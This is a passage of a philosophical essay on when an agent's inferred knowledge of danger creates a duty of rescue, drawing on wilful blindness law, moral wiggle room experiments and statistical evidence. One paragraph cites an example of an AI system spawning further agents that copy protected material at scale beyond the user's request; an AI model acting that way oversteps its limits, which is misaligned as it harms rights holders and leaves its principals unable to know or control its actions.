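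Perhaps an agent must look when it can easily do so. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, defends "obligations of inquiry", which require people to find out morally important facts when they have a reasonable opportunity. He regards these obligations as uncontroversial when the evidence is easy to get and would help a well-meaning person act better. If they cover the archive, the company's duties grow as soon as searching becomes easy, even if it has derived nothing. But this growth would come from a modest duty to watch, which the growth argument is supposed not to need. Spiekermann's examples also mostly concern the effects of a person's own conduct, such as the emissions from his flights, whereas the parcel company did not cause Ruth's fall.

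### When one part of an organisation knows

After the address program logs its conclusion, the part of the company that could call an ambulance still does not have it. The same can happen between people, for instance if a clerk in the complaints department reads the note and assumes someone else is dealing with it. Whether the company knows depends on whether we should add up what its parts know. The view that we should is known in American law as the collective knowledge doctrine.

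The best argument for adding up what a company's teams know is that the company could otherwise avoid knowing something by splitting the information between them. One team could hold the notes and another the addresses, and neither would know where anyone had fallen. Adding up also seems fair when a company already combines its records for profit. If the marketing department can find out what people in Mill Lane buy, it is hard to accept that the company cannot find out who sent a note from there.

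On the other side, a company's combined knowledge cannot guide anyone. Knowledge triggers a duty because it puts the agent in a position to respond, and nobody at the company is in that position if the conclusion exists only in a log. Adding up what employees know also brings back logical omniscience. The company would have distributed knowledge, as in Naumov and Tao's logic, so with 10,000 employees it would know every consequence of everything that any of them had learned at work. Some employees, such as company doctors and lawyers, also have good reasons not to share what they learn.

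Pacuit and colleagues accept that a group can have an obligation that none of its members has. They discuss the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, using the well-known but now disputed story that 38 neighbours watched from their windows and did nothing. In their analysis, the neighbours as a group had an obligation to protect her, but no individual neighbour had even a default obligation. This makes sense if each neighbour thought it most plausible that somebody else had already called the police, because another call would then have seemed pointless. A company has less excuse, since it can decide beforehand who will call for help.

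A middle position attributes a part's knowledge to the whole agent only if that part can act on it. In *Fish et al v. Greatbanc Trust Company et al* (2012), the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois described an earlier ruling in the same case that gives this position some support. The defendants had argued that a retirement plan knew of their alleged breaches more than three years before the lawsuit because one of its trustees, Barry Hoskins, knew. The court rejected the argument because, even if Hoskins had known, it was still in dispute whether he had the power to act on the knowledge.

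We should probably add people whose job is to pass information on. A receptionist cannot treat a heart attack, but a hospital knows about one once someone has reported it at the desk. On this view, the parcel company does not know about Ruth while the conclusion is only in the address program's log, because nobody set up that program to raise alarms. If the company had built the program to detect emergencies and an alert never reached the night manager, the company could hardly claim not to have known.

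AI systems fit poorly into existing legal rules. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that courts hold companies responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, and treat the intentions of senior officers as the company's own. Both rules start from what a human did or intended. An AI system is not a legal person, and the more it does without instructions, the harder it is to show that anyone knew what it was doing. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a market report, and the system creates further AI agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's general request is not evidence that he knew about the copying.

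This works against the growth argument, because a company that hands its reasoning to machines may derive far more conclusions while its staff know less about each of them. Mukherjee and Chang propose using features of the system as evidence about the people behind it, for instance by treating its predictions as a stand-in for foresight. The log entry would then be evidence of what the company's staff could have foreseen, and no one would have to decide whether the program knew.

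### Wilful blindness

Any rule that depends on actual knowledge gives people a reason to avoid knowing. Courts have long addressed this. In 1899, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a bank officer could be guilty of wilfully certifying a bad cheque if he had purposely avoided finding out whether the customer had any money.

The court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A manufacturer called Pentalpha had copied all but the cosmetic features of SEB's deep fryer, using a model sold overseas that had no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention that its fryer was a copy. Pentalpha was liable for encouraging another company's infringement only if it knew that company's sales infringed a patent.

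The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. This standard is stricter than recklessness, which requires only knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and negligence, which applies when a person should have known of the risk but did not. A lower court had found it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it required neither belief in a high probability nor active efforts to stay ignorant, but it found that the evidence against Pentalpha met the stricter standard anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the ruling potentially covers every federal crime that requires knowledge.

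By this test, the parcel company is not wilfully blind just because it leaves its archive unread. Its night manager would be wilfully blind if he saw a note beginning "I've fallen and can't" and deleted it without reading the rest.

Suppose instead that the company switches off the log because it keeps revealing injured customers. Switching it off is a deliberate action, but whether the company believes a call for help is highly probable depends on whether the belief is about all the notes or a single one. If one note in 100,000 is a call for help, a million notes will almost certainly include at least one, though any given note is very unlikely to be one. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* extends the logic of awareness to describe agents in roughly this position, who know that there is something they are unaware of but cannot say what it is. Pentalpha's suspicion, by contrast, concerned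 one particular fryer. If a general suspicion were enough, almost anyone with a large archive would meet the first requirement, and the test would depend almost entirely on the second.

Justice Kennedy wrote in his *Global-Tech* dissent that "Willful blindness is not knowledge". He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as much to blame as those who know. He compared a lawyer who avoids finding out that a client is lying on the witness stand with one who knowingly arranges the lie, and thought that how much the wilfully blind are to blame might depend on their reasons for staying blind.

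### Experiments on chosen ignorance

People avoid inconvenient knowledge even when it is one click away. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006) with a version of the dictator game, in which one participant divides money between himself and a stranger. The dictator chose between option A, which gave him $6 and the stranger $1, and option B, which gave each of them $5. Spiekermann reports that 74 per cent of dictators chose B.

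In a second version, the dictators still received $6 for A and $5 for B, but they did not know what the stranger would get. There was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were swapped, so that A gave the stranger $5 and B gave $1, which made A better for both of them. The dictators could click a button to see the stranger's payoffs for free. Forty-four per cent didn't click, and 86 per cent of those chose A, so more than a third of all the dictators took the $6 without checking what the stranger would get. Among those who clicked and found that A would leave the stranger with $1, only 25 per cent chose it.

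Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the findings in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty per cent of participants avoided information that was easy to get. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it.

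Spiekermann mentions another explanation, which he and a colleague had proposed. Some participants may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. They would then sincerely accept something like a duty triggered by knowledge, and take care not to trigger it.

The design of these experiments also partly explains why participants stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that the share who did so ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies. In one experiment, the share fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. Some of those who still stayed ignorant were probably not paying attention. Yet when ignorance is the default but gives people no excuse for selfishness, they readily seek the information, which suggests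 that the excuse is part of the appeal of ignorance. Ignorance is also the default for whoever holds a large archive, because notes stay unread until somebody arranges to have them read.

The experiments involve small sums and people whose own choice determines what the stranger gets, so they provide little evidence about how often anyone avoids learning that a stranger needs rescue. They do show that easy access to information does not guarantee knowledge. If the motive is to protect one's self-image, an agent without a self-image might behave differently. Hua (2026) has registered a study on this subject with large language models, *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, due to run until the end of 2026.

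### Good and bad reasons for not looking

Agents also limit what they sense for reasons unrelated to escaping duties. A messaging service may encrypt its users' messages so that nobody else can read them, and a small shop may be unable to afford to analyse its records. One way to tell these limits from evasion is to ask whether the agent would still have adopted them if knowing about a danger brought no duty to respond. The shop would, because it still couldn't afford the analysis, but a company that switched off its log only because of the injured customers would have left it on.

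Saving money is the harder reason to judge, because responding to danger costs money too. Suppose the parcel company pays $1,000 a year to run the log and $50,000 a year for staff to follow up the emergencies in it. If it drops the log to save the $1,000, it is economising on sensing, but if it does so to save the $50,000, it is avoiding the duties themselves, even though both are savings in its accounts.

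Privacy is a convincing reason not to know when the limit protects the people whose data are at stake and applies to profitable uses as well. A company that keeps its staff out of the notes altogether gives its customers privacy in return for the lost chance of rescue, while one that mines the notes for advertising and excludes only the emergencies gives them nothing. Motives are often mixed, since a company may value its customers' privacy and also be relieved not to know about their falls. In that case it makes sense to ask whether privacy alone would have been reason enough.

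A ban on blinding oneself would stop the worst evasions without requiring anyone to look for people in danger. A duty to watch would require the company to have its notes read. At ten seconds a note, a million notes would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The ban would only require the company to leave the log running, and it would require nothing of a company that never had a log. A duty to watch also needs a way to decide whom to watch, which the hospital has in Mary's case. The ban doesn't need one, because it applies to whatever information the agent would otherwise have received.

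The ban's weakness is that it treats similar companies differently. A company that has installed a log is forbidden to switch it off to escape the calls, while a competitor that never installed one has done nothing wrong. A cautious company would therefore never install one, and injured customers would be no better off.

The ban's reach depends on when it starts to apply. If it requires suspicion of a particular danger, as the test in *Global-Tech* does, an agent can still avoid much knowledge by acting early. The parcel company could delete all its notes after a day, or remove the box from its website, before it had reason to worry about anyone in particular. A broader ban would cover any limit that an agent adopts to escape duties of rescue, even with nobody particular in mind. But it would also forbid Uma to give up the pharmacy's books because she was tired of finding customers in trouble.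 Anyone who thinks that people may stay away from places where they would have to rescue someone will reject the broader ban, and must then accept that a powerful agent can often avoid knowing.

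## Whether a danger inferred counts like a danger seen

An agent can learn of a danger by seeing it or by inferring it, and premise 3 of the growth argument treats the two alike. Inferences are often less certain than sightings, so people who think an inferred danger matters less may only be responding to the uncertainty. To test the premise, we need a case in which the agent is equally sure of the danger whether it sees it or infers it.

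Suppose Leila is delivering fish to a cold store when she sees a stranger through a freezer window, hammering on the glass. The door has jammed, nobody else is on the site, and a button beside her will release it. She plainly has to press the button. Now suppose the freezer has no window, but a screen beside the button shows that the door has jammed, that the temperature inside is −25°C, and that one person went in forty minutes ago and has not come out. She can't see or hear him, but the system is so reliable that she is as sure he is there as if she had seen him. If she drove off, few people would accept the excuse that she had only inferred he was there and had not seen him.

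### Reports, lenses and splashing

In both versions the man will freeze unless Leila presses a button. When she sees him, she must act because he needs help and she can give it. Anyone who thinks she may leave after reading the screen has to identify a morally relevant difference between the two versions.

A duty to rescue can't depend on sight alone, because a report is enough to create one. Uma had to treat Sam once Ann told her he was ill. She would also have had to go if Ann had only mentioned the illness in passing, or if she had found an unsigned note about it on her doormat. Her duty therefore didn't depend on Ann's asking for help, even if ignoring such a request would also have slighted Ann.

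Seeing is also less direct than the contrast suggests. A lifeguard may watch swimmers through binoculars, and a parent may watch a baby on a monitor. A helicopter crew searching the sea with a thermal camera may see a swimmer only as a pale dot, which they have to interpret. Their position is already much like Leila's at her screen. The small differences between neighbouring cases don't prove that the first and last are alike, but anyone who draws a line between two of them should be able to say what changes there.

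Even the passer-by at Singer's pond sees only a child splashing and has to infer that the child will drown if nobody helps. A danger is a harm that hasn't happened yet, so nobody perceives all of it. Removing the window only stops Leila from seeing the person in danger, so anyone who argues that an inferred danger counts differently has to explain why seeing the person matters.

### The man at the crossroads

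The philosopher Peter Unger varied how a rescuer learns of someone's need in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one case, you are driving a vintage sedan and find a man with a badly wounded leg at a lonely crossroads. If you take him to hospital he will keep the leg, but his blood will ruin your upholstery, which is expensive to restore. Nearly everyone thinks you must take him. In a second case, you hear of the same need over a CB radio, and it seems just as wrong to leave him. In a third, a charity writes to you asking for money to save children overseas. Most people think you may throw the letter away, although a donation would cost you less than the upholstery and would save lives rather than a leg.

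The radio case suggests that people don't excuse themselves from answering the letter merely because its news is second-hand. According to Hartford's *Fellow Strangers* (2021), Unger's explanation is mainly that the children's need is not conspicuous, whereas a bleeding man holds people's attention in a way that a letter can't. People also feel that a donation is futile because so many other children will still be in need. Unger thinks that both facts affect our feelings but shouldn't affect our judgment. Many other people will also still be injured after one man is driven to hospital.

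Someone working through inferred dangers would recognize both feelings. If Uma's software gives her a list of forty customers in trouble, the list looks like any other paperwork, and one call barely shortens it, though that call may matter a great deal to the customer who gets it. If Unger is right, neither feeling justifies putting the list aside.

The radio case is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it looks. The injured man can speak for himself, and he will know if you refuse. You haven't seen him, but you have had some contact with him, while Leila has had none with the man behind the windowless door. The case shows that hearing someone can take the place of seeing him, but not that a duty to rescue can arise without any contact.

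In another of Unger's cases, the victims are near but you have no contact with them. You arrive at a holiday bungalow and find a note from a local charity asking for money to save sick and dying children, some of them next door. Unger thinks our intuitions do not condemn you for giving nothing. The philosopher Fiona Woollard disagrees. She and Hartford think we would judge you more harshly than someone in a distant country who gave nothing. Since people who have thought about the case for years disagree about the ordinary reaction to it, that reaction is weak evidence for either side.

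### Distance

Frances Kamm tries to build pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. In Near Alone, a visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond and is the only person who sees many children drowning in it. She can save one by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop the child out. In Far Alone, she is the only person who knows that many children are drowning in a distant part of the same country, and $500 will again save one. Kamm thinks the visitor has a stronger duty in Near Alone, and concludes that nearness can matter in itself.

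As described, the cases differ in more than distance, since the visitor *sees* the nearby children and only *knows* about the distant ones. Someone who shares Kamm's verdict may be reacting to the sight of the children, to their nearness, or to both.

If Kamm is right that nearness is what counts, an agent that infers a danger on another continent has a weaker duty than a passer-by at a pond. Its duty would be just as weak if it watched the danger on a live camera. Leila, a few steps from the freezer, would have the full duty whether or not she could see inside through a window. On Kamm's view, therefore, an agent that infers dangers has weaker duties only to the extent that those dangers are far away.

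Even then, distance may not lighten these duties. Kamm suggests that someone far from a victim may count as near if she controls a means of rescue that is close to the victim. She imagines people whose arms can stretch from one side of India to the other. If the reach of one's arms counts, perhaps the reach of one's equipment does too. An operator abroad who can release the freezer door over the internet would then be as near to the man as Leila is, and an agent with equipment in every town would be near to almost everyone. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that the long-arms case is a poor guide to the duties people have now, because our whole understanding of moral agency would change if people could really act like that. That is a fair objection to the long-arms case, but it doesn't apply to a remote door release, which is ordinary equipment.

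The usual reply to Kamm is Singer's, that an impartial morality cannot discount people for being far away. Kamm's explanation of why nearness matters is that each of us may give extra weight to our own interests and projects, and that this permission comes with greater responsibility for what is near us. Even if this is right about people, it is doubtful that a company or a hospital has the kind of life of its own that the permission protects.

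### Why closeness might create a duty

Unlike Kamm, *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* holds that distance has no moral importance in itself. On its account, anyone who could easily save a person from serious harm has a reason to do so, however far away that person is. It is harder to explain how this reason becomes a duty that others may enforce. If a strong swimmer on a beach watches a bather drown, a bystander who can't swim may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless he goes in. The article looks for features that normally come with closeness and could justify such pressure.

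One condition is that the victim depends on this rescuer alone. A rescuer has to learn of the danger and reach the victim in time, which people can usually do only from nearby. An agent that infers a danger can meet this condition from anywhere, and often meets it more fully than an eyewitness would. Any passer-by could have seen the man through the freezer window, but without the window only someone at Leila's screen can discover him. When an agent draws its conclusion from records that nobody else can read, no one else may be able to help the victim. Woollard goes further than the article and holds, as Hartford reports her view, that being in a unique position to help is enough to require help, even at great personal sacrifice. On that view, an agent that was the only one to infer a danger would owe more than an easy rescue.

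The article also appeals to the encounter between rescuer and victim, who often exchange words or looks. Once the rescuer has faced someone in desperate trouble, it would be appalling to walk away because helping was inconvenient. Leila has no such encounter without the window, but she may not have one with it either. If the man has already passed out, he never learns that she is there, and she still has to press the button. The article accepts that a victim may be unconscious and does not make an encounter a condition of every rescue.

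Its remaining feature is personal space. People claim a say over what happens around their own bodies, so it seems fair for them to take some responsibility for harm that occurs there. The obvious objection is that personal space extends only a few paces, while someone may have to save a swimmer a hundred yards away. The article replies that the space can stretch. A person with a stalker may demand that he stay out of sight, not just out of reach. On this argument, Leila has a duty because the man is close to her, whether or not the freezer has a window. Someone reading the same screen in another country has no such duty. The argument therefore makes the duty depend on how near the danger is, whether the agent sees it or infers it.

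Premise 3 is also supported by the article's claim that a rescuer who already has the duty cannot escape it by moving to where the victim is out of sight and hearing. Suppose Leila sees the man at the window, walks back to her van to fetch her phone, and finds another release button in the car park. She can no longer see him, but she remembers that he was there and infers from the jammed door that he still is. Her duty now rests on an inference, and nobody would call it weaker for that. It is hard to see why an inference can sustain a duty at full strength but cannot start one.

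A difference may be easier to find in enforcement. Everyone on the beach can see that the swimmer has noticed the bather, so they can judge whether their threat is fair. Nobody watching Leila can tell whether she has read the screen or understood it. Other people will often be in no position to compel an agent to act on its private inferences, even when the agent has no doubt.

### Acquaintance with a particular person

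Sight can also acquaint a rescuer with the victim as a particular person. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argues in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020) that knowing who will die makes a difference to the ethics of killing. He also claims, more generally, that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the fact that such reasons exist. If a colleague tells Uma that something about one of her patients calls for urgent treatment, she knows that she has a reason to act, but if she sees that Sam's lips have turned blue, she knows what the reason is. Setiya holds that in killing and letting die, reasons of this more particular kind depend on personal acquaintance, and that a theory of rights must partly be a theory of that relation.

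It is hard to say what acquaintance requires. Setiya (2023), in *Other People*, takes up the question through Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who based ethics on meeting another person face to face. Philosophers of language have a related puzzle about what it takes to have a particular individual in mind. Someone who finds footprints in fresh snow may think "whoever made these had big feet" without having anyone in mind. If she sees a man walking ahead of her and thinks "he has big feet", her thought is about him. Many philosophers accept that thinking about a person in the second way requires some causal connection to that person, but they disagree about how much is enough.

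On a strict reading, acquaintance requires perceiving or meeting the person. Leila would then be acquainted with the man at the window but not with the man behind the windowless door, and her reasons would be weaker in the second case. On a looser reading, acquaintance requires only that the person has left a trace the agent can use to pick him out. Leila would then be acquainted with the man in both cases, since his own badge made the entry on her screen. Setiya's interest in Levinas suggests he means something closer to a meeting.

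In two more versions of the case, Leila is abroad. In one she watches the man through a camera he doesn't know about, and in the other she reads the log. In both she can release the door over the internet, and she is again the only person who knows.

| Version | Leila is physically close | The man depends on her alone | They encounter each other | Acquaintance, strict reading | Acquaintance, looser reading |
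|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, on the site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log, on the site | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Camera, from abroad | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log, from abroad | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the strict reading of acquaintance separates the two cases in which she sees the man from the two in which she infers that he is there. So someone who rejects premise 3 because of how the agent learned of the danger, rather than because of distance or doubt, will probably need something like the strict reading.

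The strict reading also weakens duties that nobody thinks of as inferred. Suppose Ann had told Uma that a lodger Uma had never met was seriously ill. Uma would have had to go to the lodger, just as she had to go to Sam. A defender can answer this objection by saying that Uma's reason to help the lodger is slightly weaker but still ample, because saving a life easily outweighs a short walk. The same answer applies to the man behind the windowless door. If acquaintance strengthens a reason that is already sufficient, it matters when a rescue requires a large sacrifice or when the agent has to choose between victims, but it has little bearing on the duty of easy rescue.

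Acquaintance also concerns the person, not the danger, so someone can have it even when she only infers the danger. Uma has known Sam for years, and she concludes from the pharmacy's accounts that he has run out of insulin. Even on the strict reading, she has as particular a reason to call him as if she had seen the danger through his window.

### Wrongness and blame

People may react more strongly to Leila at the window because they would blame her more for leaving, not because she has a stronger duty to stay. Hartford separates whether an act is wrong from how much blame the person deserves for it. On the account Hartford uses, people deserve blame when their conduct expresses too little concern for someone, and how much concern is enough depends partly on how the two people's lives intersect. If you let a library door slam in the face of the person behind you, that person may fairly resent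 it, although a minute earlier they could have expected almost nothing of you.

Hartford's main example is Tomas, a rich Norwegian who retires to a mansion in a very poor part of South East Asia. He watches his neighbours die of malnutrition and infection and does nothing. When his friends in Oslo criticise him, he replies that they know about such suffering too and do no more about it than he does. Hartford allows that Tomas's inaction may be no more wrong than theirs, but holds that he is more to blame, because the people he faces have gained some claim on his concern and because it takes unusual callousness to be unmoved by suffering in plain view. Hartford also appeals to social convention, drawing on Richard Arneson, who holds that blame depends on whether someone had a reasonable opportunity to do right, and that a society's moral code exerts a "massive gravitational pull" on what people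 choose.

On this proposal, premise 3 still holds as a claim about duty. Leila acts just as wrongly if she ignores the screen as if she ignores the window, but she deserves somewhat less blame, because a line in a log does not move people as a desperate face does. Woollard and another philosopher, Soran Reader, reject this division between duty and blame. They think closeness or personal contact affects what morality requires, not only how harshly we may judge people who fail to do it.

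The excuse also applies less to some agents than to others, because it relies on how hard humans find it to feel compassion for people they cannot see. In a hospital with a procedure for alerts, staff can pick up the phone without feeling anything first. And if acting on alerts became normal, convention would no longer excuse those who ignored them. An agent could then deserve more blame for the same omission without any change in its duties.

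Treating inferred and seen dangers alike has an uncomfortable consequence, which Hartford discusses as the Callousness Objection. Most of us are repelled by the thought of someone hurrying past a drowning person to reach a meeting where she will earn $1,000, even if she knows that she will use the money to save ten people far away. Yet if known but unseen dangers count as much as seen ones, she seems to have chosen correctly. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* has a similar case, in which a man passes a drowning child on his way to catch the weekly plane to a famine relief operation that will stall without him. The article suggests that he must still save the child.

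Hartford replies that much of our disgust comes from presuming that the rescuer is cold, since she seems to act "like some sort of algorithm". If she makes the same choice in torment, desperately wanting to save everyone, we are less sure that it is gravely wrong. This point is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rescuer chose correctly.

Premise 3 does not depend on the outcome. Under it, an inferred danger triggers a duty just as a seen one does, which matters most when the agent can respond to both. Someone could accept this and still think the person in front of us comes first when we cannot save everyone.

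### What people judge

The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested whether distance affects people's sense of obligation in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013). People close to a victim usually have more direct information and a better chance of helping, so Nagel and Waldmann tried to vary these factors separately. In one experiment, the victims were either near or far away, and the potential helper either saw them directly or learned of them through a phone video.

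Distance had no effect, but participants thought the helper was slightly more obliged to help after seeing the victims directly than after watching the video.

This result counts against Kamm's verdict as a description of what most people think, although a philosopher may reply that most people are mistaken. It is weaker evidence about premise 3, because someone watching a phone video still sees the victims. The experiment compared direct with mediated perception and did not test inference, so the helper with the phone resembles Leila abroad with her camera rather than Leila with the log. The small drop could mean that people would feel even less obliged if the helper had only inferred the danger. It could also arise because a video leaves more doubt about what is happening or whether help will arrive in time, in which case the drop would shrink if certainty were equal.

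*On Having Very Long Arms* (Nagel and Waldmann, 2016) takes up Kamm's long arms to examine how technological means affect moral judgment. In the first study, participants judged a distant person more obliged to help when that person's means of helping were close to the victims. Combining 20 experiments, the researchers found that this was partly because people assumed nearby means would work better and partly because they saw the helper as more personally involved. Participants would probably judge an operator abroad who controls the release on the freezer door more obliged to help than one who had to send an engineer by plane. These experiments varied where the means of rescue were, not how the helper learned of the need.

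A test of premise 3 would need a helper who infers the danger from records. One group of participants could read that Leila sees the man, a second that somebody tells her about him, and a third that she works it out from the log. All three groups would need to believe that she is equally sure and that the button is certain to work. The researchers would also have to check those beliefs afterwards, because participants may treat an inference as a guess even when they are told that she is sure.

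### Sam on the list

Suppose Uma is as sure about each of the forty customers on her list from the pharmacy's accounts as she would be if she had looked through their windows. She knows Sam but has never met the other thirty-nine. If acquaintance strengthens reasons to help, she may be right to ring Sam first. If Hartford is right, she would deserve less blame for missing one of the strangers than for stepping over him in the street. But neither point permits her to ring only Sam when each call takes a minute and would save someone. Premise 3 therefore looks sound for people an agent can identify and easily help, unless the duty requires physical closeness. If it does, seeing distant people in danger on camera would no more create a duty to rescue them than inferring the danger from accounts would.

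The appeal to acquaintance is strongest where an agent's evidence does not identify anyone. If Uma could learn from the software only that about forty of the pharmacy's 40,000 customers were in trouble, and not which ones, she would have no particular person to ring or have in mind. She could be certain that people were in danger and still not be acquainted with any of them, even on the looser reading.

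## When a probability of danger amounts to knowledge of danger

Leila could treat the log at the cold store like a view through a window because the system that produced it was very reliable. Most inferences are less certain. Suppose Uma notices that Sam has not collected his insulin for two months. He may be in danger, or he may have switched to another pharmacy. Premise 3 of the growth argument therefore also depends on the strength of the inference, and it is unclear when a probability of danger amounts to knowledge of danger.

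One answer is to set a threshold, such as 95 per cent, and count any danger at least that probable as known. Many philosophers reject this because they think some kinds of evidence cannot produce knowledge, however high the probability.

### Lottery tickets and buses

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a lottery ticket with one chance in a million of winning. The draw has taken place, but the ticket's owner has not heard the result. She can be almost certain that she has lost, yet most people would say that she does not know it. If her ticket instead had one chance in a thousand, and she read in a newspaper that other numbers had won, most people would say that she knows she has lost. They would say so even if, because newspapers occasionally misprint results, the chance that she had won was still one in a million.

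The probability is the same in both cases. Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person most probably would not have held it if it were false. If the second ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, and the owner would not have thought she had lost. If the first ticket had won, she would still have thought she had lost, because the odds would have been the same. Philosophers have found counterexamples to the claim that all knowledge is sensitive, so Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal.

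Courts make a similar distinction. If a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says that a Blue Bus Company bus caused an accident, a court may find the company liable. If there is no witness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, the court usually will not. The reluctance persists at much higher probabilities. Suppose 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten bought tickets. Each attendee is 99 per cent likely to have got in without paying, but it seems wrong to convict anyone on that basis. The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments.

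Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thinks that purely statistical evidence lacks a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. In one case, two men independently shoot at a third, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was. There is a 95 per cent probability that it was Tice's, but Thomson expects her readers to be uneasy about convicting him of murder, because the case lacks what lawyers call individualized evidence. She takes this to be evidence with the right kind of causal connection. A witness's report that a taxi looked red qualifies, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to her. Evidence about a cause also qualifies, such as evidence that a taxi company gave its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl on the evening of an accident.

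Thomson sees the same gap between probability and knowledge in a man who concludes that his friend, who holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, will lose. The man is probably right, but he does not know it, and he would not know it even if the organisers had sold a million tickets. If his friend does lose, the man was just lucky to be right.

### A person's own traces

Individualized evidence can be statistical. In Thomson's example, an employer's workforce has a very different racial composition from the local population. The figures are individualized evidence that the employer rejected a particular applicant because of race, since an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. So an agent's inference from data to danger should be judged by how the data are connected to the danger, whether or not the data are statistical.

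Sam's failure to collect his insulin could be either a result of his danger or a cause of it. He may have collapsed at home and been unable to come, or he may have stopped coming, in which case going without insulin will make him ill. Uma's belief is also sensitive if customers who are well nearly always collect their insulin, because the accounts would probably show a collection if Sam were well. It makes no difference if a program reaches the conclusion by comparing Sam with thousands of other customers. The comparison shows how reliably missed collections indicate danger, much as a witness's past record shows how far to trust her.

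Uma's belief about Sam would be insensitive if she knew only that diabetic men over sixty often run out of insulin, because Sam would still be a diabetic man over sixty if he were well. Real systems often combine group statistics like this with evidence about the individual. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* (Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that estimate risk from patients' age and sex as well as their earlier self-harm and recent hospital stays. At the other extreme, *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* describes a language model that searches what teenagers type on their phones, which is evidence of each teenager's own state of mind.

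Even individualized evidence may leave a danger very unlikely. Suppose a detector flags only one safe person in a hundred. The belief that a flagged person is in danger is then roughly sensitive, because the detector most probably would not have flagged them if they had been safe. But if danger is rare enough, nearly everyone it flags is safe. The belief is then improbable and doesn't look like knowledge, and neither does the lottery belief, which is probable but insensitive.

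### Ten million people

Suppose an agent has data on 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are in serious danger. Its detector examines each person's own traces and identifies 900 of the 1,000. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 safe people, producing 99,990 false alarms. Of the 100,890 people flagged, fewer than one in a hundred are in danger. The table shows how this proportion changes if the detector gives fewer false alarms but still identifies the same 900 people.

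| False-alarm rate | False alarms | People in danger flagged | Share of flagged people in danger | Known dangers if knowledge requires 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,990 | 900 | 0.9% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 47% | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 900 | 99% | 900 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 removes 99 per cent of the false alarms, but the agent still knows of no dangers. It reaches the threshold for knowledge when the detector flags about one safe person in 211,000. A very slight improvement at that point takes the agent from knowing of no dangers to knowing of 900, and the duties that depend on its knowledge increase just as suddenly.

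The jump is so large partly because this detector gives everyone on the list the same probability. If it scored people separately, they would cross the threshold at different times and the total would rise in smaller steps. But each person would still go from having no claim on the agent to a full claim when their probability rose from, say, 94.9 to 95.1 per cent. That is hard to justify, because the person's need is the same and the agent's evidence has hardly changed.

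A threshold also leads to a contradiction when the list is long. With the best detector, the agent is 99 per cent sure about each of 910 people. If that were enough to conclude that each of them is in danger, the agent could conclude that all 910 are. But it expects about ten false alarms, so it should be almost certain that some of them are not in danger.

### Acting before knowing

Suppose a supplier mixes up two batches of insulin pens, so that a box of 100 contains 95 duds and five good pens, all with the same label. Sam takes one home before Uma hears of the mistake. Uma plainly ought to ring him, even though she does not know that his pen is a dud by the standards of Thomson and of Enoch and colleagues. Her evidence is like the evidence against Tice, and she would have believed the pen was a dud even if Sam had picked a good one.

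A defender of the knowledge condition can reasonably reply that anyone with a 95 per cent chance of having a dud is in danger, and that Uma knows Sam has that chance. But Uma also knows that every one of the pharmacy's 40,000 customers is at some small risk. We still have to decide how much risk counts as danger, and the answer seems to depend on how burdensome it would be to help.

Courts have more reason than Uma to be wary of bare statistics. A wrongly convicted man may go to prison, whereas a false alarm takes a minute of Sam's time on the phone. Enoch and colleagues defend the courts' caution mainly because of how it affects incentives. If a court would convict anyone in the stadium because of the crowd's overall record, nobody there would have a reason to buy a ticket. They don't think the law should value knowledge for its own sake. They would rather their children live under a legal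 system that convicts fewer innocent people than under one that convicts only when it has knowledge. The same reasoning applies to rescue, since a parent would want the alarm that saves more children. Even courts accept purely statistical evidence in some cases, and *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) gives lawsuits over toxic substances as an example.

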